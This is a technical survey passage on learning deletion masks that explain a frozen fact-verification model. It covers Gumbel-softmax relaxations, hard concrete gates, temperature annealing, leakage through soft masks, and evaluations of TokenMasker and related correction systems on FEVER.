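The verifier now receives only whole words and placeholders during training, but the gradient can be misleading in another way. Suppose that hiding a word completely lowers −log *p*(NEI) from 3.0 to 0.2, and that nearly all of the drop occurs as the mask value rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The straight-through version measures the slope only at 0 and 1, where the curve is nearly flat, so the masker gets almost no signal about a word that decides the verdict. A soft mask value near 0.5 would fall on the steep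 part of the curve. Maddison and colleagues also point out that nobody had shown that straight-through gradients are the gradients of any loss function, whereas the soft version gives unbiased gradients of a smoothed loss.

Jang and colleagues compared the estimators' losses (lower is better) on images of handwritten digits, using networks with hundreds of random binary units. One task was to complete a digit from its upper half, and the other was to generate digits. At test time, all the binary units were exactly zero or one.

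| Estimator | Loss, completing digits | Loss, generating digits |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 72.0 | 112.2 |
| MuProp (REINFORCE with a better baseline) | 58.9 | 109.7 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 58.5 | 105.0 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 59.3 | 111.5 |

A good baseline removed most of REINFORCE's disadvantage in the first task. When Maddison and colleagues compared the relaxation with strong variants of REINFORCE, it usually did better in the generative networks with non-linear layers but did worse in those with linear layers.

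The soft version had the lowest loss in both of Jang and colleagues' tasks, although they trained it on values between 0 and 1 and tested it on values of exactly 0 or 1. This result may not carry over to evidence masks, because the layers that received the soft values in their experiments were also learning and could adapt to them, but a frozen verifier cannot.

### Gates that can reach exactly 0 and 1

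The relaxed value *z* is never exactly 0 or 1, so a soft mask always leaves a trace of a hidden word and always slightly alters a kept one. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, wanted to switch off parts of a neural network completely while it was training, and their *hard concrete gate* can do the same for words. It takes two more steps after *z*:

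1. Stretch *z* from the range 0 to 1 to a slightly wider range, −0.1 to 1.1, by computing 1.2*z* − 0.1.
2. Clip the result, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.

Louizos and colleagues used a fixed temperature of 2/3. For a token with *a* = 1, three draws give:

| *u* | *z* | After stretching | Mask value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.051 | −0.038 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.557 | 0.568 | 0.568 |
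| 0.7 | 0.941 | 1.029 | 1 |

Over all draws, this token is fully visible 7% of the time, fully hidden 35% of the time and partly hidden the remaining 58%.

The gate also makes the L0 penalty easy to compute. The probability that the mask value is not exactly 0 is σ(*a* − τ ln(0.1/1.1)), which at τ = 2/3 is σ(*a* + 1.60), or 0.93 for *a* = 1. Summing this probability over the tokens gives the expected number of words that are at least partly hidden, with no sampling noise and a gradient for every logit. For a sufficiency mask, the penalty uses the probability that the value is not exactly 1, which by symmetry is σ(1.60 − *a*).

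One drawback is that a clipped draw passes no gradient from the verifier to the masker, but the penalty still supplies one. If nearly all the draws for a token are clipped to 0 or 1, its logit changes mainly because of the penalty. Louizos and colleagues acknowledge the missing gradients but don't expect them to cause trouble, since many neural networks also contain units that pass no gradient for part of their range.

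Bastings and colleagues keep the stretching and clipping but start from a different distribution, the *Kumaraswamy* distribution, and call the result *HardKuma*. The masker outputs two positive numbers per token, *c* and *d*, instead of one logit, and a uniform *u* becomes

*k* = (1 − (1 − *u*)^(1/*d*))^(1/*c*)

before stretching and clipping. With *c* = *d* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.3, *k* is 0.26 and the final value is 0.21. With these settings, 16% of draws are exactly 0 and 21% exactly 1. Bastings and colleagues chose the distribution because it closely resembles the well-known Beta distribution, whose two parameters have an intuitive effect on its shape. Depending on them, the values can cluster around a single point or at the two ends.

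"Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables" compares HardKuma with a reimplementation of Lei and colleagues' system, which samples binary masks and trains with REINFORCE. On beer reviews, with both systems selecting about the same share of words, 98.1% of the words HardKuma selected for appearance were in passages people had marked, against 94.8% for the REINFORCE system. For palate, the figures were 89.8% and 80.5%. On five-class sentiment classification of film reviews, HardKuma reached 45.8% accuracy with about 40% of the text, compared with 42.2% for the REINFORCE system and 47.4% for a classifier that read everything. The two systems also controlled length differently, so smoother gradients may not account for the whole difference.

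### The training step

With the soft relaxation, a training step for a deletion masker looks like this:

```
a = masker(claim, evidence)              # one logit per evidence token
u = random numbers between 0 and 1       # one per evidence token
z = sigmoid((a + ln(u / (1 - u))) / tau)

m = z                                    # soft version
# straight-through version instead:
# m = round(z) + z - stop_gradient(z)

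mixed = (1 - m) * embeddings + m * placeholder
p     = verifier(claim, mixed)           # weights stay frozen
loss  = -ln(p[NEI]) + lambda * mean(m)

change the masker's weights to lower the loss
lower tau if the schedule says so
```

In the straight-through line, the two *z* terms cancel when the program computes the mask, leaving only the rounded value. `stop_gradient` makes the program treat the second *z* as a constant when it computes gradients, so the first *z* supplies the gradient. For a hard concrete gate, the program would stretch and clip *z* and replace `mean(m)` with the closed-form penalty divided by the number of tokens.

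After training, no noise is necessary. The simplest rule hides every token with a positive logit.

### Cooling from 5 to 0.1

Since high temperatures give steady gradients and low ones give realistic masks, many people start high and cool down, which is called *annealing*. Dai and Goebel lower the temperature exponentially. At step *k* of *K*,

τₖ = τ₀ · e^(−γ*k*), where γ = (1/*K*) · ln(τ₀/τ_K)

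They start the temperature at τ₀ = 5, update it every 100 steps and end at τ_K = 0.1. Training on the film reviews takes about 21,900 steps, from 35 passes through 20,000 reviews in batches of 32. If the cooling lasts for the whole run, each update lowers the temperature by about 1.8%.

| Share of the run completed | τ | Draws with *z* between 0.05 and 0.95, for *a* = 1 | Largest possible gradient, 1/(4τ) |
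|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 100% | 0.05 |
| 25% | 1.88 | 99% | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 70% | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.27 | 30% | 0.94 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 12% | 2.5 |

The temperature falls below 1 after 41% of the run, so mask values near 0 and 1 are the most likely for more than half of training.

If the temperature drops too fast, the masker must learn its choices from very noisy gradients. At τ = 0.1, a token whose logit has reached 3 has a value between 0.05 and 0.95 in only about 3% of draws. The other 97% give it almost no gradient, so an accidental early preference for hiding it could last a long time. Fast cooling may be especially harmful when the evidence repeats itself, as in "He is a singer known for his vocals", where a nearly hard mask has to hide "singer" and "vocals" together. With a softer mask that partly hides every word, each of the two may get some credit before both are fully hidden.

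Cooling too slowly has the opposite effect, because the masker trains mostly on blends that it won't produce in use. At τ = 5, a token with a logit of −1 is on average 45% hidden, but the final rule keeps it because its logit is negative. If every token had such a logit, rounding would restore the whole sentence, as it does for the mask that hides each token by a third. If the temperature is still high when training ends, training won't have corrected this mismatch.

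Maddison and colleagues measured this kind of gap by comparing the relaxed network's loss with its loss after the units were set to hard values. Above a certain temperature, the network encoded information in precise intermediate values, and performance fell when those values were removed. For binary choices, they recommend a temperature of at most 1, at which the distribution has no peak between 0 and 1, and suggest starting the search around 2/3.

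Annealing may not be necessary. Maddison and colleagues kept the temperature fixed and did not find annealing important in their experiments. Louizos and colleagues also kept it fixed, at 2/3. Jang and colleagues used a fixed temperature of 1 for completing digits. For generating digits, they cooled it from 1 to 0.5, and they report that a variety of schedules performed well. Dai and Goebel call annealing common practice, but their ablation experiments don't vary the schedule.

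Their schedule also doesn't have the effect the table suggests, because they use the straight-through version. Their classifier receives hard masks throughout training, so the temperature changes only the gradients. At τ = 5 nearly every token gets a similar, small gradient, whereas at τ = 0.1 a few tokens get large gradients and the rest get almost none. Blended words never reach the classifier, so the selector can't learn to rely on them during slow cooling.

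Dai and Goebel mainly aim to give the selector a better training signal than noisy gradients alone. They first train a large selector and classifier, the *teacher*, and then train a smaller pair, the *student*, to match both the teacher's relaxed choices and its predictions. Both pairs use the same temperature, so the student matches soft preferences at first and nearly hard ones by the end. On film reviews, with about 10% of tokens selected, this raised the accuracy of one small model from 88.1% to 90.6%.

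The effect was larger on small photographs divided into 196 patches, of which about 15% were selected. The smallest model improved from 79.7% to 93.6%, and the standard deviation across ten runs fell from 5.4 percentage points to 0.3. A medium-sized model reached 96.7% by matching only the teacher's selections, almost the same as the 96.8% from matching everything. Matching only the teacher's predictions gave 70.2%, worse than the 88.9% without a teacher. This suggests that the hard part of training was finding a good mask, which a masker for a frozen verifier also has to learn to do.

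### How hidden words leak through soft masks

A partly masked embedding still contains information about the word. If the mixture is (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*b*, where *x* is the word's embedding and *b* is the placeholder's, anyone who knows *m* and *b* can recover *x* by subtracting *m*·*b* and dividing by 1 − *m*. Apart from rounding errors, this is exact for any *m* below 1, even 0.99. A classifier trained together with the selector can learn to amplify these traces. A frozen verifier can't, but it may still react to them, so a low *p*(NEI) under a soft mask could come from words the mask is meant to hide.

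Information about a masked word can also leak through the layers of the network. In models such as BERT, each layer mixes information between tokens, so after a few layers the vector for "powerful" also carries information about "vocals". Hiding the vector for "vocals" at that point doesn't remove this information from the vector for "powerful".

*EASE* (Li, Einolghozati and colleagues, 2021) dealt with this leak in a system that summarises news articles. An *extractor* selects the tokens to keep, and an *abstractor* writes the summary from them. The system encodes the kept tokens again from scratch instead of reusing the extractor's vectors for them, because those vectors contain information about the hidden tokens. Dai and Goebel likewise apply the mask to the token embeddings before the classifier's other layers process them. A masker for a frozen verifier also needs to change the embeddings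 before they enter the verifier, as in the pseudocode above.

Li and colleagues also tried two ways of hiding a token. One mixes its embedding with that of the mask token from BART, the language model they started from, and the other prevents the remaining tokens from drawing information from it. They saw no significant difference between the two. Their system kept about half of each CNN/Daily Mail article and scored 43.96 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with human-written summaries, compared with 44.16 for BART given the whole article. On XSum, a dataset whose summaries reuse less of the article's wording, their system scored 42.70 and BART scored 45.14.

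They trained at a temperature of 0.01, far below the final temperature in Dai and Goebel's schedule. At this temperature, a token with a logit of 1 has a value between 0.05 and 0.95 in only about 1% of draws. Traces of hidden words are therefore rare, but useful gradients are too. Training still worked, at least when the abstractor was trained alongside the extractor.

### From random masks to a finished one

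Even at a temperature near zero, the random masks in training differ from the finished mask. If "his", "baritone" and "vocals" each have a logit of 1, training hides all three together in only 39% of draws (0.73 cubed), but the finished mask always hides them. The mismatch is worse if each of the nine tokens has a 40% chance of being hidden, because a training mask then hides 3.6 of them on average and the finished mask hides none. The straight-through version doesn't prevent this, because its masks are random too. The mismatch disappears only when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

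Other rules for the finished mask have their own mismatches:

- Li and colleagues keep a fixed percentage of the tokens, the ones with the highest probability of being kept. This guarantees the length, but if the extractor is confident about fewer tokens than the percentage allows, the rule fills up the rest with tokens that training masks usually hid.
- Louizos and colleagues remove the noise and then stretch and clip σ(*a*). For *a* = 1 this gives 0.78, which is neither hidden nor kept. A token gets an exact 0 or 1 only if its logit is below −2.4 or above 2.4.
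- Bastings and colleagues check which is most probable for each word: exactly 0, exactly 1 or something in between. In the last case they use an average value, so some words remain partly hidden.
- Chen and Ji (2020), in *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, draw random masks in training but multiply each embedding by its probability of being kept at test time. A word with a 30% chance of being hidden enters the classifier at 70% strength. Their aim was a classifier that concentrates on important words, and their method has no finished mask that separates hidden words from kept ones.

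One can measure how much the mismatch matters by counting how often the finished masks change the verdict to NEI on held-out claims. The training loss doesn't measure this, because it is an average over masks used only during training.

### Training without sampling

Hou, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TEFM*, leave out the random numbers altogether. Their system works on structured data such as hospital records, not on sentences. It compresses each record into a few codes, from which a language model predicts, for example, whether a patient died in hospital. To explain a prediction, a network gives every feature of the record a value between 0 and 1 through an ordinary sigmoid, and the record is multiplied by these values. The loss has three parts:

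- how far the masked record's compressed representation moves from the original
- how much the prediction changes, measured by KL divergence
- the sum of the values for keeping features, with a weight of 0.1

Backpropagation can't pass through the language model in their set-up, so they train a small classifier to imitate it and use this classifier to measure how the prediction changes. After training, they keep the features with the highest values, up to a chosen percentage, and compress the reduced record again before the language model makes its prediction.

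Without noise, training is simpler and the gradients are steadier, but nothing discourages intermediate values. At low temperatures, random noise makes a value of 0.5 unreliable, so the masker has to move its logits towards the extremes to produce a predictable result. A plain sigmoid can produce exactly 0.5 every time, and a penalty on the sum or mean of the values does not prevent this. Hou and colleagues instead rank the values and let the researcher decide how many features to keep.

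The table shows how accurately the language model predicted deaths from the reduced records. With the full records, its accuracy was 82.1%. SHAP is a widely used method that scores each feature's contribution to a prediction.

| Features kept | TEFM | TEFM, without the first part of the loss | SHAP | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 81.3% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 65.3% |
| 10% | 77.0% | 72.3% | 74.3% | 60.4% |
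| 5% | 74.7% | 71.8% | 70.5% | 54.9% |

The ranking was informative, and it held up better than SHAP's when few features remained. Much of the benefit came from keeping the compressed representation close to the original, a step that has no exact counterpart in a text verifier. Hou and colleagues didn't compare their mask with a sampled one, so it is unclear whether leaving out the noise helped or hurt. The accuracies measure agreement with the patients' actual outcomes, not with the model's own predictions on the full records.

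## Experiments that judge masks by their effect on the classifier and on corrected text

The most direct test of a deletion mask is to run the frozen verifier on the masked evidence and count how often the verdict changes to NEI. A more practical test is to have another program fill the gaps and check whether the new text is correct. Shah and colleagues ran both tests on TokenMasker, which later researchers reused to correct false claims and to help other verifiers.

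### How TokenMasker works

TokenMasker used ESIM as its verifier, a network that compares two sentences using *LSTMs*, which read a text one word at a time. ESIM was trained on FEVER, with random sentences from near the decisive ones as the evidence for NEI. Such a sentence is usually about the same person or film but probably doesn't settle the claim, so the verifier can't recognise NEI just from a change of topic.

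The masker computes a mask in four steps:

1. A *BiLSTM*, which reads a text in both directions, turns each word of the claim and the evidence into a vector.
2. An attention mechanism compares each evidence word with the claim words and adds a weighted sum of the claim vectors to the evidence word's own vector. The vector for "vocals" therefore depends on what the claim is about.
3. A second network reads these combined vectors in order.
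4. A sigmoid turns the result for each evidence word into a mask value between 0 and 1.

In training, these values set how far each word is blended with the placeholder, and rounding them gives the finished mask. Without random noise, the masker gives the same pair the same mask until its weights change. As with the noise-free masks for hospital records, nothing prevents the values from settling in the middle of their range. Maskers of this kind first used Gumbel sampling in 2021.

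Training ran for up to 100 passes through the data and stopped early after ten passes without improvement. Shah and colleagues measured improvement as the percentage of pairs with an NEI verdict after masking minus the percentage of words hidden, so a one-point rise in NEI verdicts offsets a one-point rise in hidden words.

They also tried to guide the masker with the phrases from their search, which had found a working deletion mask for 38% of the supported and refuted pairs. If several phrases of the same length worked, they took the one with the highest *p*(NEI). They added the mean squared difference between the masker's values and the phrase mask to the loss, but only for the 38% of pairs with a working mask.

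### Verdicts at different penalty weights

Shah and colleagues trained the masker with six values of λ, the weight of the sparsity penalty, with and without this guidance. They measured the NEI rate and the share of words hidden on supported and refuted pairs from FEVER's development set. For another 151 pairs (75 supported and 76 refuted), they marked by hand the smallest set of words whose removal would make the evidence neutral. *Precision* is the share of the masker's hidden words that people had also marked, and *recall* is the share of the marked words that the masker hid.

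| Guidance | λ | NEI after masking | Words hidden | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | 5.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| yes | 0.4 | 80.0% | 26.3% | 27.2% | 75.1% |
| yes | 0.3 | 77.0% | 27.5% | 25.9% | 71.6% |
| yes | 0.2 | 81.6% | 31.1% | 23.1% | 74.8% |
| yes | 0.1 | 80.5% | 34.7% | 21.9% | 77.8% |
| yes | 0 | 80.0% | 37.1% | 22.6% | 81.7% |
| no | 0.5 | 5.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| no | 0.4 | 87.8% | 25.0% | 25.9% | 68.5% |
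| no | 0.3 | 5.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| no | 0.2 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 22.4% | 78.7% |
| no | 0.1 | 91.2% | 48.9% | 17.0% | 85.3% |
| no | 0 | 91.6% | 100% | 9.3% | 100% |

The unguided masker at λ = 0.4 did best by the criterion of Shah and colleagues, turning 87.8% of verdicts into NEI by hiding a quarter of the words. Hiding all the words raised this only to 91.6%. For the remaining 8.4% of pairs, the verifier still output "supported" or "refuted" with every evidence word hidden. Those verdicts must come from the claim, or perhaps from the length of the evidence, so failing to change them is hardly a flaw in the masker.

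Guidance made training more reliable but lowered the NEI rate, 80.0% against 87.8% at λ = 0.4, for about the same number of hidden words. One reason may be that the target masks are unbroken phrases, so the masker learns to hide neighbouring words even where hiding scattered ones would work better.

The last row also shows that people marked about 9% of the words as needing to be hidden, because the precision of a masker that hides everything equals the share of words people marked. Out of every 100 words, the unguided masker at λ = 0.4 hides 25, including about six of the nine that people marked, whereas 25 random words would include only about two. The verifier may use the other 19 words even though people don't, or the masker may be hiding them needlessly. Restoring them one at a time would distinguish these cases, but Shah and colleagues report no such test.

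### Why did some maskers hide nothing?

The masker hid nothing at λ = 0.5, with or without guidance, and the unguided masker also hid nothing at λ = 0.3. Either hiding nothing has the lowest loss at these settings, or training failed to find a better mask. A training failure is much more likely, but this is an inference from the table, because Shah and colleagues don't report the loss after masking.

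With nothing hidden, 94.9% of the pairs got a verdict other than NEI. For these pairs, *p*(NEI) was below 0.5 because another verdict was more probable, so −log *p*(NEI) was above 0.69. Hiding nothing therefore has an average loss of at least 0.65. The average is probably much higher, since a pair with a *p*(NEI) of 0.05 contributes 3.00. The unguided mask from λ = 0.4 hides a quarter of the words, which would add a penalty of only 0.125 at λ = 0.5. Even if hiding nothing had a loss of only 0.65, this mask would have a lower loss if its own −log *p*(NEI) averaged less than 0.53.

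Comparing values of λ leads to the same conclusion. Raising λ increases the loss of any mask that hides something, but it doesn't affect the loss of hiding nothing. If the mask from λ = 0.4 has a lower loss than hiding nothing at that setting, it must also have a lower loss at λ = 0.3, by a wider margin. At λ = 0.5 its loss is only 0.025 higher than at 0.4, so it would still be lower than the loss of hiding nothing unless the difference at 0.4 was 0.025 or less.

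The collapse also seems to have happened early. Shah and colleagues used the difference between the NEI rate and the share of hidden words to decide when to stop training. This difference is 5 percentage points for the collapsed maskers and 63 for the best one. If they kept the best version from each run, no training pass in the collapsed runs ended with a mask much better than hiding nothing.

The sigmoid may explain why the masker couldn't recover. During backpropagation, it multiplies each word's gradient by *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the word's mask value. This factor is 0.25 when *m* is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when *m* is 0.01. At the start of training, the penalty pushes every mask value down, and the verifier's gradients may not help much, because they come from sentences in which every word is partly blended with a placeholder. Once all the values are close to zero, hardly any gradient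 remains to raise them.

Another possibility is that the mask values settled at around 0.4, never reaching zero, and rounding turned them into an empty mask. The average mask value before rounding would show whether this happened.

There is only one result per setting, so the collapse at λ = 0.3 could be an unlucky run. Shah and colleagues describe learning without guidance as "very unstable". But we should expect the unguided masker to hide everything at λ = 0, where there is no penalty. The guided masker hid only 37.1% there because the phrase masks still discouraged it from hiding more.

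### What would random masks do?

The NEI rate of 87.8% is hard to interpret because Shah and colleagues did not test how often a random mask of the same size would also produce NEI.

Suppose the evidence has 20 words, two of which state the decisive fact, and a random mask hides five words. If the verifier needs both decisive words, hiding either one makes it predict NEI, and a random mask succeeds 45% of the time. If the verifier needs only one of them, the mask has to hide both, and it succeeds only 5% of the time. A learned mask with a 50% success rate would therefore be little better than random in the first case but far better in the second. These figures assume that the verifier reacts only to the missing facts. If gaps alone sometimes make it predict NEI, random masks will succeed more often.

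The same problem affects the comprehensiveness score, the drop in probability when the rationale is removed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats this drop as a test of whether the rationale contains information that meaningfully influenced the prediction. But removing other words might have the same effect, so DeYoung and colleagues also report the score for words ranked at random.

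*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) describes a version of this control for networks that combine several kinds of input, such as text and images. The experiment masked either the 5% to 30% of features that an explanation method ranked highest or the same number of features chosen at random. On every dataset, masking the top-ranked features hurt performance more than masking random ones.

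For an evidence mask, the equivalent control is to hide the same number of random words in the same sentence, repeat this many times, and compare the NEI rates. Even this may be too easy to beat, because random masks hide a lot of words like "the" and "of", and a masker could do better just by mostly hiding names and numbers, whatever the claim. A stricter control would also match the types of words hidden.

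If a mask clearly beats such controls, the hidden words together affect the verifier's output more than other words do. But the mask may hide a few decisive words along with many irrelevant ones, and the verifier may also use words that the mask leaves visible. In the earlier example about a powerful voice, a mask that hides only "vocals" leaves "powerful" visible, although the verifier uses both.

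### Rewriting outdated sentences

Shah and colleagues built TokenMasker to update Wikipedia sentences, so they also tested it on that task. After the masker removed the words that contradicted a new claim, a second network, the *generator*, wrote a new sentence from the claim and what remained of the old one. No one had a large collection of outdated sentences paired with claims and corrections, so they trained the generator to restore masked words in sentences that already agreed with their claims.

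The generator reads the claim and the masked sentence through separate *encoders*, which lets it control how much it takes from each. Shah and colleagues tested the system on 201 outdated sentences with known corrections and scored the results with *SARI*, which compares the words a system adds, deletes and keeps with a person's edits. For a fifth of the test cases, crowd workers also rated the output's grammar and its agreement with the claim on a scale of 1 to 5.

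| System | SARI | Grammar | Agreement with claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the claim | 15.9 | 3.75 | 3.65 |
| TokenMasker with an ordinary generator | 26.5 | 3.28 | 2.75 |
| TokenMasker with the two-encoder generator | 31.5 | 3.85 | 4.00 |
| Human edits | – | 4.80 | 4.70 |

In one case, the old sentence gave the release date of the film *Rio 2* as April 11, 2012, and the claim gave the year as 2014. The full system changed only the year. It did worse on a sentence about the producer Albert S. Ruddy, where the claim gave his birth year as 1930 instead of 1940. The system updated the year to match the claim, but it also changed his birthday to a date in December and his birthplace from Canada to China. Shah and colleagues blame the masker, which had deleted too much, so the generator filled the gaps with invented details.

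These scores are weak evidence about the masks in general. Both systems with TokenMasker used the same masks, so the gap between 26.5 and 31.5 comes from the generator. Measuring what the masks contribute would require testing the two-encoder generator on unmasked or randomly masked sentences. The closest comparison is a two-encoder system that received the original sentence and scored 15.1, but it also could not copy words from its input, and either difference could explain the low score.

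The generator can also make up for a mask that leaves part of the contradiction in place. If the verifier didn't find that the new sentence supported the claim, the program gave the claim more weight and generated another sentence, until the verdict was "supported" or the weight reached a limit.

### Training a verifier on rewritten evidence

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues used the rewritten sentences as training data to make verifiers less dependent on give-away phrases in FEVER's claims. They rewrote the evidence for 41,850 refuted pairs so that it supported the same claims. A claim with a give-away phrase could then appear with either supporting or refuting evidence. They also added paraphrased refuting evidence so that machine-written sentences would not appear only in supported pairs.

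They then trained a BERT-based verifier and tested it on the *symmetric* dataset, whose pairs are designed so that give-away phrases don't help. They also made a larger version of the test set by adding 500 supported pairs with evidence rewritten by crowd workers and the 500 refuted pairs that the workers had started from.

| Added training data | Accuracy, test set | Accuracy, larger test set |
|---|---|---|
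| None | 66.1% | 77.0% |
| Paraphrased claims as evidence | 64.6% | 77.4% |
| TokenMasker with an ordinary generator | 63.7% | 78.5% |
| TokenMasker with the two-encoder generator | 67.8% | 80.0% |

On the original test set of 534 pairs, the improvement from 66.1% to 67.8% means about nine more pairs were classified correctly, a 5% reduction in errors. Shah and colleagues report a 13% reduction for the larger set, where the error rate fell from 23% to 20%. The 500 refuted pairs in the larger set come from FEVER's training data, which may be one reason every verifier did better on that set.

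When the ordinary generator filled in the same masks, accuracy on the original test set fell to 63.7%, below the result without any added data. So whether the masks seem useful depends heavily on the generator. Even a clear improvement would only show that the new sentences made good training examples, because the BERT verifier trained on them is a different network from the ESIM verifier that the masks are meant to explain.

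### Correcting claims instead of evidence

Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, assumed that the evidence was right and corrected the claim to match it. For example, "France is in South America" should become "France is in Europe". The evidence might also support "France is a republic", but this would not correct the error.

Their system first masks words in the claim, and a *corrector*, based on the language model T5, then fills the gaps using passages retrieved from Wikipedia. They compared five ways to choose the words:

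- TokenMasker, applied to the claim so that hiding the words would turn the verdict into NEI
- LIME, which hides different combinations of words, records how a classifier's output changes, and fits a simple model that gives each word an importance score
- a BERT language model that masks the words it finds least predictable, without consulting a verifier
- a heuristic that masks every claim word that doesn't appear in the retrieved evidence
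- random masks covering half of the claim, which is about as much as TokenMasker and LIME hid.

The random masks make this a much better test than the experiments on rewriting evidence. The SARI scores in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1 and are not comparable with those of Shah and colleagues, because Thorne and Vlachos calculated the average differently. "Annotated evidence" means the masker received the sentences people had marked in FEVER instead of retrieved passages.

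| Masker at test time | Evidence for the masker | Corrector trained on random masks | Corrector trained on the same masker's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 0.390 | 0.390 |
| Language model | none | 0.389 | 0.370 |
| LIME | retrieved | 0.419 | 0.412 |
| LIME | annotated | 0.447 | 0.433 |
| TokenMasker | retrieved | 0.452 | 0.426 |
| TokenMasker | annotated | 0.441 | 0.447 |
| Words not in the evidence | retrieved | 0.478 | 0.422 |

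With the corrector trained on random masks, TokenMasker beat random masking by 0.062 when it used retrieved evidence, but the comparison isn't quite fair because TokenMasker hid nothing in 41% of the claims, and the corrector then copied them unchanged. Copying scores well when the claim was already correct, as it was for 41% of the test claims. Thorne and Vlachos don't report whether the two groups were mostly the same claims. They attribute the empty masks to noise in the retrieved evidence. If the retrieved passages neither support nor refute a claim, the verdict is already NEI, so a deletion masker doesn't need to hide any tokens.

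With annotated evidence, TokenMasker hid at least one word in every claim, and it still beat random masking by 0.051. This is the better comparison because the masks were of similar size and the same corrector filled them, so TokenMasker does find words worth replacing more often than random masking does. LIME scored slightly higher under the same conditions, at 0.447 against TokenMasker's 0.441.

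However, the best masker in the table is the heuristic, which doesn't consult a verifier. Human ratings of 200 corrections per system also favour it:

| Masks in training | Masks at test time | Claims corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Random | words not in the evidence | 40.0% |
| Random | LIME | 24.0% |
| TokenMasker | TokenMasker | 23.9% |
| Words not in the evidence | words not in the evidence | 20.0% |
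| LIME | LIME | 19.8% |

The ratings again depended heavily on the program that fills the gaps. The heuristic's success rate rose from 20% to 40% when the corrector had trained on random masks, even though the masks at test time were identical. Thorne and Vlachos think random masks give the corrector more varied practice. Shah and colleagues' original generator, trained and tested with TokenMasker's masks, corrected only 5% of the claims, even with annotated evidence.

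Some of the examples show why the quality of a correction is poor evidence of what a verifier relies on. The claim "Ghost, the film was released in 1994" has the wrong year, but the masker hid every word except "in 1994". The corrector therefore could not fix the claim, although the retrieved evidence gave the right year, 1990. The same mask could still succeed as a deletion mask, because no evidence can settle a claim that has lost its subject. In another example, a claim that *Exit the King* "is by man", the masker hid every word. That mask does not show which words matter, yet the corrector still produced a correct sentence that named the author.

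To correct a claim, a masker has to find the wrong words, but to explain a verdict, it has to find the words the verifier uses. These are often the same, since a sound refutation of the claim about *Ghost* depends on the year. But it also depends on the title, which is correct and should stay. If a verifier refutes a claim because of a give-away phrase, a faithful mask would hide that phrase and might leave the factual error in place.

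### Corrections with fewer masks or none

Later work on the same data relied less on verifier-dependent masks. He, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Improving Factual Error Correction by Learning to Inject Factual Errors* that the bottleneck is finding the error before correcting it. If the masker hides the wrong words, the corrector can hardly recover.

They used masks only to create training data. They trained one network to restore false claims from masked versions, then applied it to masked true claims so that it would fill the gaps with errors. They used the resulting pairs of false and true claims to train a corrector, which needs no mask when it corrects a new claim. The corrector scored 65.6 on SARI (now on a scale from 0 to 100), compared with 47.8 for the heuristic system of Thorne and Vlachos and 44.9 for a version with masks from a verifier. ChatGPT, given eight examples,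 scored 58.4.

He and colleagues also compared random masks with the heuristic at both stages of making the data:

| Masks for learning to restore false claims | Masks for adding errors to true claims | SARI |
|---|---|---|
| Random | random | 60.0 |
| Heuristic | heuristic | 61.3 |
| Random | heuristic | 58.5 |
| Heuristic | random | 65.6 |

The heuristic worked better when the masks had to find errors, and random masks worked better when there was no error to find and variety mattered more. How well random masks score therefore depends on the task, which is another reason not to use the final SARI score as a general measure of mask quality.

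Masks can still help large language models correct claims. In *Mask-to-Correct+*, Santra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) chose names and other phrases that were relevant to the claim but different from each other, masked them, and asked a language model to correct the claim using retrieved evidence. With the same retrieval method, the SARI score on FEVER rose from 41.7 without masks to 49.2 with them for Llama 2, and from 46.9 to 50.4 for Qwen 2.5.

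But the prompt contains the original claim as well as the masked one, so the language model can still see every word, and the mask only marks words that may need changing. The system also tries up to ten masks per claim and keeps the best-scoring correction, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Santra and colleagues found that their masks and the heuristic generally beat random masks. They set the random masks to 15% of the words because higher percentages gave worse corrections. That choice makes the baseline strong but doesn't control for mask size.

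### Giving the hidden words to another verifier

The words that a deletion mask hides can also be pointed out to a second verifier, without rewriting any text. In *Distilling the Evidence to Augment Fact Verification Models*, Portelli, Zhao and colleagues (2020) retrained TokenMasker for this purpose, replacing ESIM with RoBERTa, a stronger language model. RoBERTa had already been trained on MultiNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. They added the words the masker selected to the full evidence and gave both to three other verifiers.

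| Verifier | FEVER, without selected words | FEVER, with them | Symmetric, without | Symmetric, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 73.90% | 75.12% | 49.16% | 52.24% |
| NSMN | 72.88% | 74.56% | 53.35% | 54.56% |
| BERT | 84.16% | 84.33% | 71.12% | 71.49% |

Every verifier improved, but BERT, the strongest, gained less than half a percentage point on either dataset. Only two of the six gains were statistically significant at the 5% level: NSMN's on FEVER and BiDAF's on the symmetric pairs. Portelli and colleagues also report that the selected words made the verifiers less dependent on give-away phrases, citing a smaller drop in accuracy between FEVER and the symmetric pairs. The drop was smaller for BiDAF and BERT, but NSMN's was slightly larger with the selected words (20.0 points) than without them (19.5).

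The added words were already in the evidence, so any benefit must come from the selection. The simplest explanation is that the masker picks out relevant words, which helps a weaker verifier focus on them. But the selection can also reveal RoBERTa's prediction for the pair. If RoBERTa already outputs NEI for the full evidence, the masker has little need to select any words, so the second verifier could use a short list as a sign that the answer is probably NEI. Adding the same number of random words would test both explanations, because the lists would be the same length but would not point to relevant words. If accuracy rose as much as before, the length of the list would be enough to explain the gain. Portelli and colleagues don't report this comparison.

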